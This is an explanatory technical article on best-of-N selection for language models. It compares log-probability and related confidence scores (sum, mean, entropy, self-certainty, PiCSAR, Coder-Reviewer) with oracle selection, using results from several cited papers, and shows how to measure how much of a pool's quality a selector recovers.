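# Log-probability as a proxy for quality in best-of-N selection

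## What best-of-N selection does

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a rule scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. This is a form of test-time compute, meaning extra computation when the model answers instead of during training. The method depends on the score. The score that needs the least extra computation is the probability the model gave each answer, because the model already computes it while writing. But it is not clear whether a high probability is a good reason to prefer one answer to another.

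### The probability of an answer

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model first computes a raw score for each token, here 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

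The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

In the toy case, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each factor is at most one, so the product cannot grow as the answer gets longer, and an answer of ordinary length has a tiny probability even if each of its tokens was a likely choice. For example, if an answer has 1,100 tokens with a probability of one half each, the product is about 10⁻³³¹, which is too small for the usual double-precision format, so the computer rounds it to zero.

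This is called underflow, and Jurafsky and Martin give it as the reason software stores the logarithms of probabilities and adds them instead of multiplying the probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82, that of 0.77 is −0.26, and the log-probability of "all the" is their sum, −1.08. The 1,100-token answer has a manageable log-probability of −762. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and more probable text has a log-probability closer to zero. Many systems divide the sum by the number of tokens to get a mean log-probability.

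### Why one prompt gives different answers

A program could also take the most probable token at every step. This procedure, called greedy decoding, produces the same text every time, so N runs would yield N copies of one answer. Random sampling yields different answers because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Two attempts at a mathematics problem may differ at the third word and then use different methods and reach different results.

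Temperature controls how much the samples vary. The program divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 flattens the four probabilities to between 0.23 and 0.27.

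The best sampling temperature depends on how many answers are drawn. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on a code-writing model with 679 million parameters. A temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model had one try at each problem, and 0.8 worked best when it had 100 tries and needed only one success. They attributed the difference to diversity, since a hundred near-copies of the same answer are little use if that answer is wrong.

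### Draw, score, keep

The procedure itself is short.

1. Draw N answers to the prompt, independently of one another. Each of them is a candidate.
2. Score every candidate.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

*SCATR* (2026) writes the last two steps as one formula, y* = argmax f(y_j), where f can be any scoring function. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) use a reward model for f, which is a separate model trained to rate answers. When f is log-probability, no second model is necessary. *REWIND* (2026), which repairs faulty reasoning as it unfolds, uses this version as a baseline. The model writes ten answers at temperature 1.0, a second pass computes the mean log-probability of each, and only the answer with the highest mean counts towards the accuracy figure. The scoring pass uses the model's original probabilities, before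 any temperature or filtering of unlikely tokens, so sampling and scoring are separate choices.

The word "score" can mean either the task reward or a proxy for it. The task reward is the quality that the user wants, such as a program that works, a correct final number, or a reply that a person would rate highly. A proxy is a number the selector can compute when it has to choose. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by treating an answer's quality as an unknown quantity Q, which the selector must approximate from something measurable. When quality means human approval, nobody observes the task reward directly either, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons to predict the reward. A reward model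 is therefore also a proxy, but unlike log-probability, it has learned from judgements of quality.

Oracle selection is a hypothetical procedure that uses the task reward itself to pick the best of the N candidates. No real selector can do better on the same candidates. Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. When answers are either right or wrong, oracle selection's accuracy equals coverage, because the oracle succeeds exactly when at least one candidate is correct.

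Coverage can grow quickly with N. If a single draw is acceptable with probability p, then at least one of N independent draws is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, a formula that *RSRCC* (2026) uses to justify best-of-N. Chen and colleagues' model wrote a correct function for adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list with probability 0.17, so ten draws have about an 84% chance of including at least one correct version. For a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, the probability was 0.005, and even a hundred draws have only a 39% chance. The formula does not cover the third step of the procedure. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), more samples widen coverage, but wider coverage improves accuracy only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

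### A hundred versions of one function

A programmer gives a coding tool the name of a function and a comment describing what it should do. The tool's model writes 100 versions. The programmer has no tests to run and doesn't want to read all 100, so the tool returns the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

Chen and colleagues measured how well selection by mean log-probability works on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they had built. Each problem has a description and an average of 7.7 tests, which served as the task reward. Their strongest model, Codex-S, was a GPT model fine-tuned on public code and then on correct standalone functions. A single sample from it passed the tests on 37.7% of the problems. When they drew 100 samples and kept the one with the highest mean log-probability, the figure rose to 44.5%. Oracle selection, which uses the tests to choose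 a sample, reached 77.5%. On roughly 54 of the 164 problems, therefore, the pool contained a working function but the rule selected a broken one. Summed log-probability did worse than the mean in a test on a related model, where it could fall slightly below random selection.

Selecting by probability scored 44.5%, almost seven points higher than a single sample, without using a test or a second model. Picking a correct sample whenever the hundred included one would have gained about forty points, so the rule achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement.

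There are good reasons to expect log-probability to indicate whether an answer is correct, though Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, call this intuition "too simple". Developers train a language model to give high probability to text that people have written, and then to answers that people have written as good examples. Jurafsky and Martin explain that models can answer questions because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the tokens "Charles" and "Darwin" become probable. If most of that text is correct, correct answers should on the whole be more probable than incorrect ones.

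Zenn and Geiping found that, across the different questions of a benchmark, more probable answers are correct more often for most of the models and subjects they tested. A model that is familiar with a question tends to give its answer a high probability and also to get it right. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and there the correlations between probability and correctness were scattered evenly on both sides of zero. Of their six benchmarks, only MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, had a positive average correlation. A score can therefore separate easy questions from hard ones quite well and still be nearly useless for choosing among 100 versions of one function.

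Drawing more candidates does not fix this. The highest log-probability in a pool never falls as the pool grows, but the quality of the selected answer need not improve. Zenn and Geiping note that in the limit the rule returns the mode, the model's most probable answer. In *ARCS*, Pathak (2026) recorded log-probability and quality for a small model that writes analog circuit designs token by token. The model chose among its N designs by mean log-probability alone, and a circuit simulator then scored the selected design out of 8. The results below are for 80 specifications.

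| N | Mean log-probability of the winner | Winners that simulate correctly | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.16 | 72.5% | 5.01 |
| 3 | −0.82 | 85.0% | 5.48 |
| 5 | −0.74 | 85.0% | 5.40 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 77.5% | 5.14 |
| 20 | −0.57 | 82.5% | 5.18 |
| 50 | −0.52 | 82.5% | 5.10 |

The log-probability rises with every increase in the number of candidates, while the reward peaks at three candidates and then loses most of its gain. The peak may well be sampling noise, because in a second comparison, on 16 specifications with five random seeds, Pathak got a reward of 5.16 from one candidate, 5.05 from three and 5.18 from twenty. In both runs, large pools improved the reward very little. Higher rewards were possible, since a plain random search that simulated 200 designs per specification and kept the best one scored 7.28.

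### Where the choice matters now

The most direct use of best-of-N selection is in serving answers to people. Jacobson and colleagues call it a widely used method and study how much computation and time it takes on a busy server. Fifty candidates require fifty generations. Even if the server can generate them all in parallel, the batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, and under heavy load some candidates have to wait before they can start. Jacobson and colleagues therefore draw a small first batch, and add a second only if the best reward so far is low and the server has been quick. This approach depends on a reliable score. With a poor one, the user waits longer and pays more for an answer no better than the first draw.

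Developers can also use selection to build datasets. A developer can have a model answer many questions, keep the answers to which it gave the highest probability, and train the model on those. This is attractive because no one has to check the answers. Zenn and Geiping warn that a model which is not yet accurate enough at the task would reinforce its own errors this way. *RSRCC*, a benchmark about changes between satellite or aerial images of one place, uses best-of-N ranking to select which candidates to keep. A bad choice there does more lasting harm than a bad reply in a chat, because it stays in the dataset and affects everyone who uses it.

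Best-of-N selection also applies to agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines, booking systems or code interpreters. An agent can propose several actions, or run a whole task several times in parallel, and one of the results must then be selected. Some of the methods that Niu and colleagues survey use the model's own probabilities to do this in long tasks, where two attempts rarely match closely enough to hold a vote. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) uses a second model to choose the best of five candidate tool calls. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, the agent alone succeeded in 48.7% of cases on average. When the same agent wrote the candidates, the success rate was 47.3% with one version of the selector and 52.5% with another.

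## Turning token probabilities into a score

Several formulas turn token probabilities into one score per answer, and the choice of formula can change which candidate scores best. In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and ℓ_t is the log-probability the model gave to token y_t.

### Sum and mean

Summed log-probability is the log-probability of the whole answer:

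sum = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T.

It costs almost nothing, but it favours short answers. An extra token can only lower the score or leave it where it was, so a long answer needs very probable tokens to beat a short one. Mean log-probability removes this penalty by dividing by the number of tokens:

mean = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T) / T.

Papers often report perplexity instead of the mean log-probability. Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus that mean, so the answer with the lowest perplexity is always the one with the highest mean log-probability.

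Suppose a model writes a wrong answer of 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.20, and a right answer of 60 tokens with an average of −0.10. The wrong answer has the higher total log-probability, but the right one has the higher mean. Suppose a third candidate gives the same wrong answer and then repeats one line for another 80 tokens. After a few repetitions the next token is almost certain, so these 80 tokens might have an average log-probability of −0.01.

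| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 20 | −4.0 | −0.20 |
| Right | 60 | −6.0 | −0.10 |
| Wrong, padded with repetition | 100 | −4.8 | −0.048 |

The padding reverses the ranking by mean, so the padded wrong answer now scores higher, at −0.048 against −0.10 for the right one. It also has the higher sum.

Both failures occur in practice. In *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) sampled Python programs from a Codex model and found that the sum was biased towards short programs, many of which contained only a "return" or "pass" statement. The mean was biased towards long programs, many of them repetitive. When they planted bad programs among the real samples, the sum tended to rank an effectively empty function near the top, and the mean did the same for a function that printed the numbers from 1 to 50 on separate lines.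 With either score, accuracy fell as the pool grew, which they attributed to the greater chance of drawing such a program. Simple filters helped by discarding trivial functions and any program that a standard compression tool could shrink to less than a quarter of its size.

### The Codex experiment

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of both scores on code in 2021, using HumanEval. Ranking samples by mean log-probability beat a random pick, but ranking by the sum could do slightly worse than a random pick. With Codex-S, a version of Codex given extra training on correct functions, ranking by the mean beat a random pick by 11.6 percentage points, averaged over pools of 1 to 100 samples. That gain was more than two points larger than the gain with Codex.

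Their oracle curve rises much faster. For Codex, oracle selection solves 28.8% of the problems with one sample, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred.

The 11.6 points also overstate what a user would gain. A random Codex-S sample at temperature 0.8 solves 32.2% of the problems. The reported figure for a single attempt is higher, at 37.7%, probably because Chen and colleagues set the temperature to zero. Someone who wanted only one answer would use that better setting. Choosing from a hundred samples by mean log-probability solves 44.5%, which is about 12 points above a random sample from the pool but only 7 above a single attempt at the better setting.

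The advantage of the mean also depends on the model. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) compares it with choosing the medoid, the candidate that is on average most similar to the others. On HumanEval, with one Codex model, selecting by the mean gave correct solutions to 60.4% of the problems, compared with 51.5% for the medoid. With Llama-13B, an open model, the figures were 22.1% for the mean and 23.1% for the medoid.

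### Using the whole distribution

Log-probability uses only the token that the program happened to draw. In the toy example with four possible next tokens, the probabilities were 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so the log-probability is −0.82 if the program draws "all" and −2.53 if it draws "that". Other scores measure how concentrated the distribution was, whichever token came out of it. The best-known is entropy. Writing p_t(j) for the probability of vocabulary token j at position t,

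H_t = −Σ_j p_t(j) log p_t(j).

The toy distribution has an entropy of 1.21. It would be 1.39 if all four tokens were equally likely, and zero if one of them were certain. Low entropy means high confidence, so an answer's score is the negative of the average entropy over its positions.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a different measure of concentration. Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution. With a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

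self-certainty = −(1 / (T·V)) Σ_t Σ_j log(V · p_t(j)).

The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. For the toy distribution it is 0.20.

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it depends mostly on the likely tokens, whereas self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and depends mostly on the unlikely ones. Take two distributions over four tokens that both give the first token 0.97. If the others get 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If they get 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the entropy falls only slightly, to 0.14, but the self-certainty nearly doubles, to 4.10. In a real vocabulary, most of the terms in self-certainty belong to tokens that no sensible continuation would use. The formula alone doesn't explain why those terms should indicate a correct answer, and Kang and colleagues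 chose self-certainty because it performed best in their tests.

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in LiveBench-Math from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used each score to pick an answer from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Self-certainty was the only score whose accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates. Accuracy with perplexity, entropy and two related scores levelled off or declined after 16. Responses with no readable final answer can't explain the difference, because they were excluded. When the researchers included such responses in a test on the MATH benchmark, the responses tended to have perplexity scores that indicated confidence. In many of them, the model had repeated itself, stopped early or never finished its reasoning. The other scores also rose with the length of a response, while self-certainty hardly did.

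The gains from larger pools were still small. On MATH, the candidate with the highest self-certainty was correct 54.6% of the time with 8 candidates and 56.7% with 64, compared with 49.1% for the first readable answer. Self-certainty also beat greedy decoding at writing code, where answers seldom match and voting is impractical.

### Finding a weak stretch in long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an average over all of them can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score parts of the text. They start from the k most probable tokens at each position:

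C_t = −(1/k) Σ log p_t(j), summed over the top k tokens.

A high C_t means a peaked distribution, although the minus sign makes it look like a measure of doubt. If one token takes nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 have very low probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise the score. If k covered the whole vocabulary, the average of C_t would equal self-certainty plus a constant.

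Fu and colleagues combine these token scores in several ways:

- Average confidence is the mean of C_t over the whole text.
- Group confidence is the mean over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens.
- Lowest-group confidence is the smallest group confidence anywhere in the text, and bottom-10% confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth.
- Tail confidence is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its conclusion.

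Lowest-group confidence can also save computation, because the program can abandon a candidate as soon as one window falls below a threshold. A longer text has more windows that could fall below it, so the rule may penalize sound reasoning for being long. The window size also has to suit the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) uses windows of 64 tokens instead of 2,048 because its problems need less reasoning.

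### Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately

In a long solution, the final answer is only a few tokens, so it barely affects the total log-probability. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, compute its probability separately. If r is the reasoning and a is the final answer,

score = log p(r | x) + log p(a | instruction, r, x).

The first term is the sum of the token log-probabilities over the reasoning. A variant called PiCSAR-N divides this sum by the length of the reasoning. For the second term, the program appends an instruction to state the final answer and measures the probability the model then assigns to the answer it gave, which requires one more model run per candidate. Without the instruction, the probability of an answer would also depend on what the model might write after it.

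Leang and colleagues tested each part of the score separately. The results below are the percentages of MATH500 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

| Selector | N = 6 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability of the reasoning | 53.1 | 51.5 |
| Mean log-probability of the reasoning | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| Log-probability of the answer only | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| PiCSAR | 53.3 | 53.9 |
| PiCSAR-N | 51.5 | 51.6 |
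| Oracle selection | 72.8 | 82.2 |

With six candidates, adding the answer term to the sum gains only 0.2 points. With 32, the answer term adds more because the sum alone gets worse. But going from six to 32 candidates raises PiCSAR by only half a point, while oracle selection gains more than nine.

The order of sum and mean is also the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the mean scored 18.4% with 32 candidates, below the 25% expected from guessing. Leang and colleagues argue that penalising length helps because correct reasoning tends to be concise. For this model, the lowest-ranked solutions averaged 65 sentences and the highest-ranked 16, though a score that penalises length would produce some of that difference anyway. But with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and six candidates, the mean beat the sum on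 MATH500 by 65.6% to 63.5%. Neither is a safe default without testing on the model and task at hand.

PiCSAR's largest gains came with small reasoning models on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.4% of the 2024 problems on average with a single sample, and 61.1% when PiCSAR chose from six. On the 2025 problems, it rose from 41.3% to 51.1%. Choosing by the sum alone gave 57.8% in 2024 and 51.1% in 2025, so again most of the improvement came from ordinary log-probability. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

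### Scoring the prompt given the answer

The scores so far measure how probable the answer is given the prompt. One can also measure how probable the prompt is given the answer. A function that only prints the numbers from 1 to 50 may be easy to predict once it has begun, but it gives no hint that the task was to find the decimal part of a number.

Chen and colleagues tried this with a model they had trained to write descriptions of code. They chose the program for which this model gave the original description the highest probability, a method called back-translation. It beat random selection but did worse than choosing by mean log-probability, and they noted that it appeared to overfit quickly.

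Zhang and colleagues combined the two directions. Their Coder-Reviewer score is

score = log p(y | x) + log p(x | y).

The same model computes both terms. For the second, the program puts the code before the description and measures the probability of the description. This takes an extra model run per candidate but no extra training. The description is the same for every candidate, so the second term doesn't have the length bias that affects the sum.

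Bayes' rule shows what the second term adds. It gives log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y), and log p(x) is the same for all candidates. Ranking by the Coder-Reviewer score is therefore equivalent to ranking by

2 log p(y | x) − log p(y).

The last part penalizes code that would be probable for any task, such as an empty function. The equivalence is only approximate in practice, because a language model's probabilities in the two directions may not be consistent.

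The prompt term alone can give a high rank to code that copies the description into a comment. Zhang and colleagues planted such a program too, and found that combining the prompt term with the probability of the code reduced the biases of both. Across six datasets and eight models, the combined score improved accuracy by up to 17 points over the probability of the code alone.

A later use of the idea gave weaker results. Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Explain-then-Translate*, had GPT-3.5 explain a program in words before translating it into another programming language. They sampled 20 explanations and chose one using a weighted combination of the two probabilities. For translation from Python to Racket, a random explanation led to a correct program 41.1% of the time, the chosen one 43.5% and the best one 70.2%. When they generated 20 new programs from each chosen explanation,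 the success rate was 40.7%, so the gain disappeared. For Python to Java, a gain of about two percentage points remained after the same check.

### What each score requires

| Score | Probabilities needed | Extra model runs per candidate | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Each chosen token | None | Short answers |
| Mean | Each chosen token | None | Long, repetitive answers |
| Entropy | Whole vocabulary at each position | None | Long answers |
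| Self-certainty | Whole vocabulary at each position | None | Occasional false high scores |
| Top-k, tail and lowest-group confidence | The k most probable tokens at each position | None | Confident errors |
| PiCSAR | Each chosen token, and the answer after an instruction | One | Short reasoning |
| Coder-Reviewer | Each chosen token, and the prompt given the answer | One | Reduced, but shares those of its parts |

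Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute all of these scores. With a hosted model, the options depend on what the provider returns. If it returns only text, the user can compute none of them. If it also returns the probabilities of the chosen tokens and a few alternatives at each position, the user can compute the sum, the mean and the top-k scores, but not exact entropy or self-certainty. Coder-Reviewer also requires probabilities for text the user supplies, which is a separate feature from probabilities for text the model writes. Access can also end without notice. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* lacks some results because the Codex service shut down during the work.

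When a generator's token probabilities are unavailable, a second model can sometimes score its outputs. Tang and colleagues used an open model, CodeGen2, to score GPT-3.5's explanations. Leang and colleagues found that accuracy changed little when a smaller model computed PiCSAR's answer term.

### Picking one candidate or weighting a vote

Several of the best-known results for confidence scores come from voting, which is a different procedure from keeping the single highest-scoring candidate. In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, the program returns the final answer that the most candidates share. A confidence score can be used to weight the votes. Voting only works when answers are short enough to compare.

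Kang and colleagues tested both procedures with self-certainty. In their weighted vote, based on the Borda count voting system, the candidate with confidence rank r gets (N − r + 1)^p votes. With p = 0 this is a plain majority vote, and as p grows it approaches selecting the most confident candidate. The table gives accuracy on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Selector | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
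| First readable answer | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Candidate with the highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| Borda vote, p = 1.2 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| Final answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9 | 32.9 |

With 64 candidates, the weighted vote gains 15 points over the first answer, and the plain vote alone gains more than 14. Averaging the confidence of all candidates that share an answer does much worse than not selecting at all, because an answer that appears only once is judged on a single score. A larger pool contains more such answers, so one of them is more likely to have an unusually high score.

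PiCSAR seems to contradict this, since it picks one candidate and still beat majority voting in most of Leang and colleagues' comparisons. But majority voting did poorly in their experiments. On MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, a vote among six candidates scored 46.3%, below the roughly 50% of greedy decoding. Kang and colleagues got 58.6% from eight votes with the same model on the full MATH test set, where their first-answer baseline was also about 50%. The two experiments used different prompts and sampling settings, which may explain much of PiCSAR's lead over voting. When Leang and colleagues used PiCSAR to weight a vote, its MATH500 score rose from 53.3% to 62.5%. Their table for this comparison should be read with some caution, because one entry, for another benchmark, is higher than the pool's coverage, which is the maximum score any selector can reach.

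All the results in *Deep Think with Confidence* come from voting. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 solutions to each problem with each of five open reasoning models, then repeatedly drew 512 of them and took a vote among those. Over 23 combinations of model and benchmark, the plain vote averaged 83.0% accuracy, and weighting each vote by average confidence did not change that figure. Discarding the 90% of solutions with the lowest confidence before voting raised accuracy to 83.9% with average confidence, 84.4% with lowest-group confidence and 84.5% with tail confidence.

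The best-known result in "Deep Think with Confidence" is 99.9% on AIME 2025, from the open model GPT-OSS-120B with tail confidence. A single solution scored 91.8% and the plain vote 97.0%, so the filter gained a little less than one problem out of 30 over the plain vote. The abstract also reports a saving of up to 84.7% in generated tokens, but that comes from a different experiment, which stopped weak solutions early and scored 97.9%. The run that reached 99.9% generated every solution in full.

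Discarding so many solutions can also lower accuracy. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, keeping the tenth of solutions with the highest average confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 84.3% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is most confident in a wrong answer. They suggest discarding only the bottom tenth when stability matters, which avoids most of the losses but gains almost nothing over a plain vote.

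## Measuring how much of the available quality a selector finds

When a coding tool returns a broken function from a pool of 100, either none of the 100 worked or the selector passed over some that did. The accuracy of the returned answers doesn't show which happened. To find out, a developer also has to label the rejected candidates, which is possible on test prompts whose task reward is known, such as programming problems with hidden tests.

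### One pool, three curves

The measurement uses a fixed pool of candidates.

1. Draw M candidates for each test prompt, with the sampling settings of the system that will be deployed. M should be larger than any N of interest.
2. Compute the selector's score for every candidate, for example its mean log-probability.
3. Label every candidate with its task reward, by running tests, checking final answers or collecting ratings.
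4. For each n up to M, work out what best-of-n would have returned, and average over the prompts.

This gives three curves plotted against n, the number of candidates. The confidence curve is the average log-probability of the selected candidate, the selector curve is its average task reward, and the oracle curve is the average reward of the best candidate among the n. The baseline is random choice, a flat line at the average reward of the whole pool. A selector whose curve falls below that line does worse than choosing at random.

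The candidates and labels don't depend on the selector, so one pool can be used to compare many selectors. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) saved eight candidate patches for each of 500 software repair tasks and ran different selectors on the same patches, so no selector could do better just by chance of getting better patches.

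### Averaging over every subset

To estimate best-of-4 from a pool of eight, a program could draw four candidates at random many times and record the winner. An exact formula makes this unnecessary. Rank the candidates by score, with the highest first. The candidate at rank i wins a subset of size n if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are M − i candidates below it, so its chance of winning is

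w_i = C(M − i, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) derives this estimator for samples ranked by log-probability or by a preference model.

Suppose a pool has eight candidates, and those at ranks 2, 4 and 7 are correct.

| Rank | Mean log-probability | Correct? | Chance of winning, n = 2 | Chance of winning, n = 4 |
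|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | No | 7/28 | 35/70 |
| 2 | −0.15 | Yes | 6/28 | 20/70 |
| 3 | −0.20 | No | 5/28 | 10/70 |
| 4 | −0.25 | Yes | 4/28 | 4/70 |
| 5 | −0.30 | No | 3/28 | 1/70 |
| 6 | −0.35 | No | 2/28 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.40 | Yes | 1/28 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.45 | No | 0 | 0 |

The selector curve is the sum of each candidate's chance of winning times its task reward. At n = 4 this gives (20 + 4 + 0)/70, or 0.343. The confidence curve uses the same chances but replaces task reward with log-probability. The oracle curve uses the same calculation as the selector curve, but with the candidates ranked by task reward. When answers are either right or wrong, it is simpler to count the subsets that contain only wrong answers, because the oracle fails only on those. At n = 4 these are five of the 70 subsets, so the oracle scores 65/70.

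| n | Winner's log-probability | Selector | Random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.275 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.393 | 0.375 | 0.643 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.929 |
| 8 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

The selector gains slightly at n = 2, falls below random choice at n = 4 and fails completely at n = 8, while the winner's log-probability rises throughout. That rise gives no information about quality, because the winner's rank on any score, even a random number attached to each candidate, would rise in the same way. Jacobson and colleagues show that, without ties, the winner's expected rank depends only on the pool size M and the draw size n. Counting from the top, it is (M + 1)/(n + 1), which here gives 4.5, 3, 1.8 and 1 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

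*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) handles ties by averaging the chances of winning over all candidates with the same score. Sorting the list alone would favour whichever tied candidate came first in the file. Exact ties are rare with log-probabilities, except between identical texts, but common with other scores. Jacobson and colleagues stored their reward model's outputs in a low-precision number format, and only 6–40% of the values in a prompt's pool were distinct, depending on the configuration.

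### The selection gap and the recovered share

The selection gap is the oracle's reward minus the selector's. In the example it is 0.25 at n = 2, 0.586 at n = 4 and 1 at n = 8. To compare pools of different quality, it helps to divide the selector's gain over random choice by the largest gain that was possible:

recovered share = (selector − random) / (oracle − random).

The share is 1 for a perfect selector, 0 for one that matches chance, and negative for one that does worse. At n = 4 in the example, it is (0.343 − 0.375)/(0.929 − 0.375), or about −0.06. The share over many prompts is calculated by averaging each of the three rewards before dividing. A prompt whose candidates are all correct or all wrong has a denominator of zero, so its own share is undefined.

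The recovered share depends on the starting point. When Chen and colleagues selected from 100 Codex-S samples by mean log-probability, the recovered share was 27% measured from a random sample in the pool, but only 17% measured from a single attempt at the better temperature. The first figure measures how well log-probability ranks the pool, and the second measures what a user gains by moving from one sample to 100. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report a recovered share of 78.3% for their best-known result, measured from a separate single run that solved 67.0% of the tasks. Measured from the pool's average of 68.4%, the share would be about 75%.

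### A weak selector or a weak pool

Comparing the three rewards shows whether to improve the selector or the candidates. If the oracle scores far above the selector, correct candidates exist and a better selector could find them. If the selector scores close to the oracle, only better or more varied candidates can help. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) recommends making this comparison first, because the oracle's lead over a reference answer is the most any selector can add with those candidates.

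Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared four pools on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks. For each pool, a language model compared the patches in pairs, and the patch with the most wins became the answer. These are the results for three of the pools, with accuracies in per cent.

| Model that wrote the patches | Random | Selector | Oracle | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69% |
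| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27% |

For GPT-5.4 nano, the main limit is the pool. With a fuller selector that first filtered out doubtful patches, the system solved 76.4% of the tasks, and in 89% of its failures, none of the eight patches worked. Drawing 16 patches instead of eight raised the oracle score only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Gemma's pool has a lower oracle score, but its selector also falls almost 14 points short of that score, so improving the selector would come first for Gemma.

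Accuracy alone can hide a decline in a selector's performance. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics word problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues used eight saved answers per problem to calculate results for smaller pools. They tried a critic, which scored each answer separately, and a comparator, which judged answers in pairs. A randomly chosen answer was correct 49.1% of the time.

| N | Oracle | Critic | Critic's recovered share | Comparator | Comparator's recovered share |
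|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6 | 57.0 | 54% | 60.2 | 77% |
| 4 | 75.0 | 61.2 | 47% | 69.7 | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6 | 62.8 | 40% | 75.5 | 77% |

The critic's accuracy rises with every increase in N, but it finds a smaller share of the available quality. Its top score was tied on 56% of problems when there were two answers to choose from and on 93% when there were eight, so in larger pools it often couldn't choose between the top candidates. A selector can also do worse than simply taking the first answer. On CommonGen, where a model must write a sentence that includes a set of required words, selection reduced success from 80.5% for the first answer to 73.0%, because the comparator's preferences didn't match the requirement.

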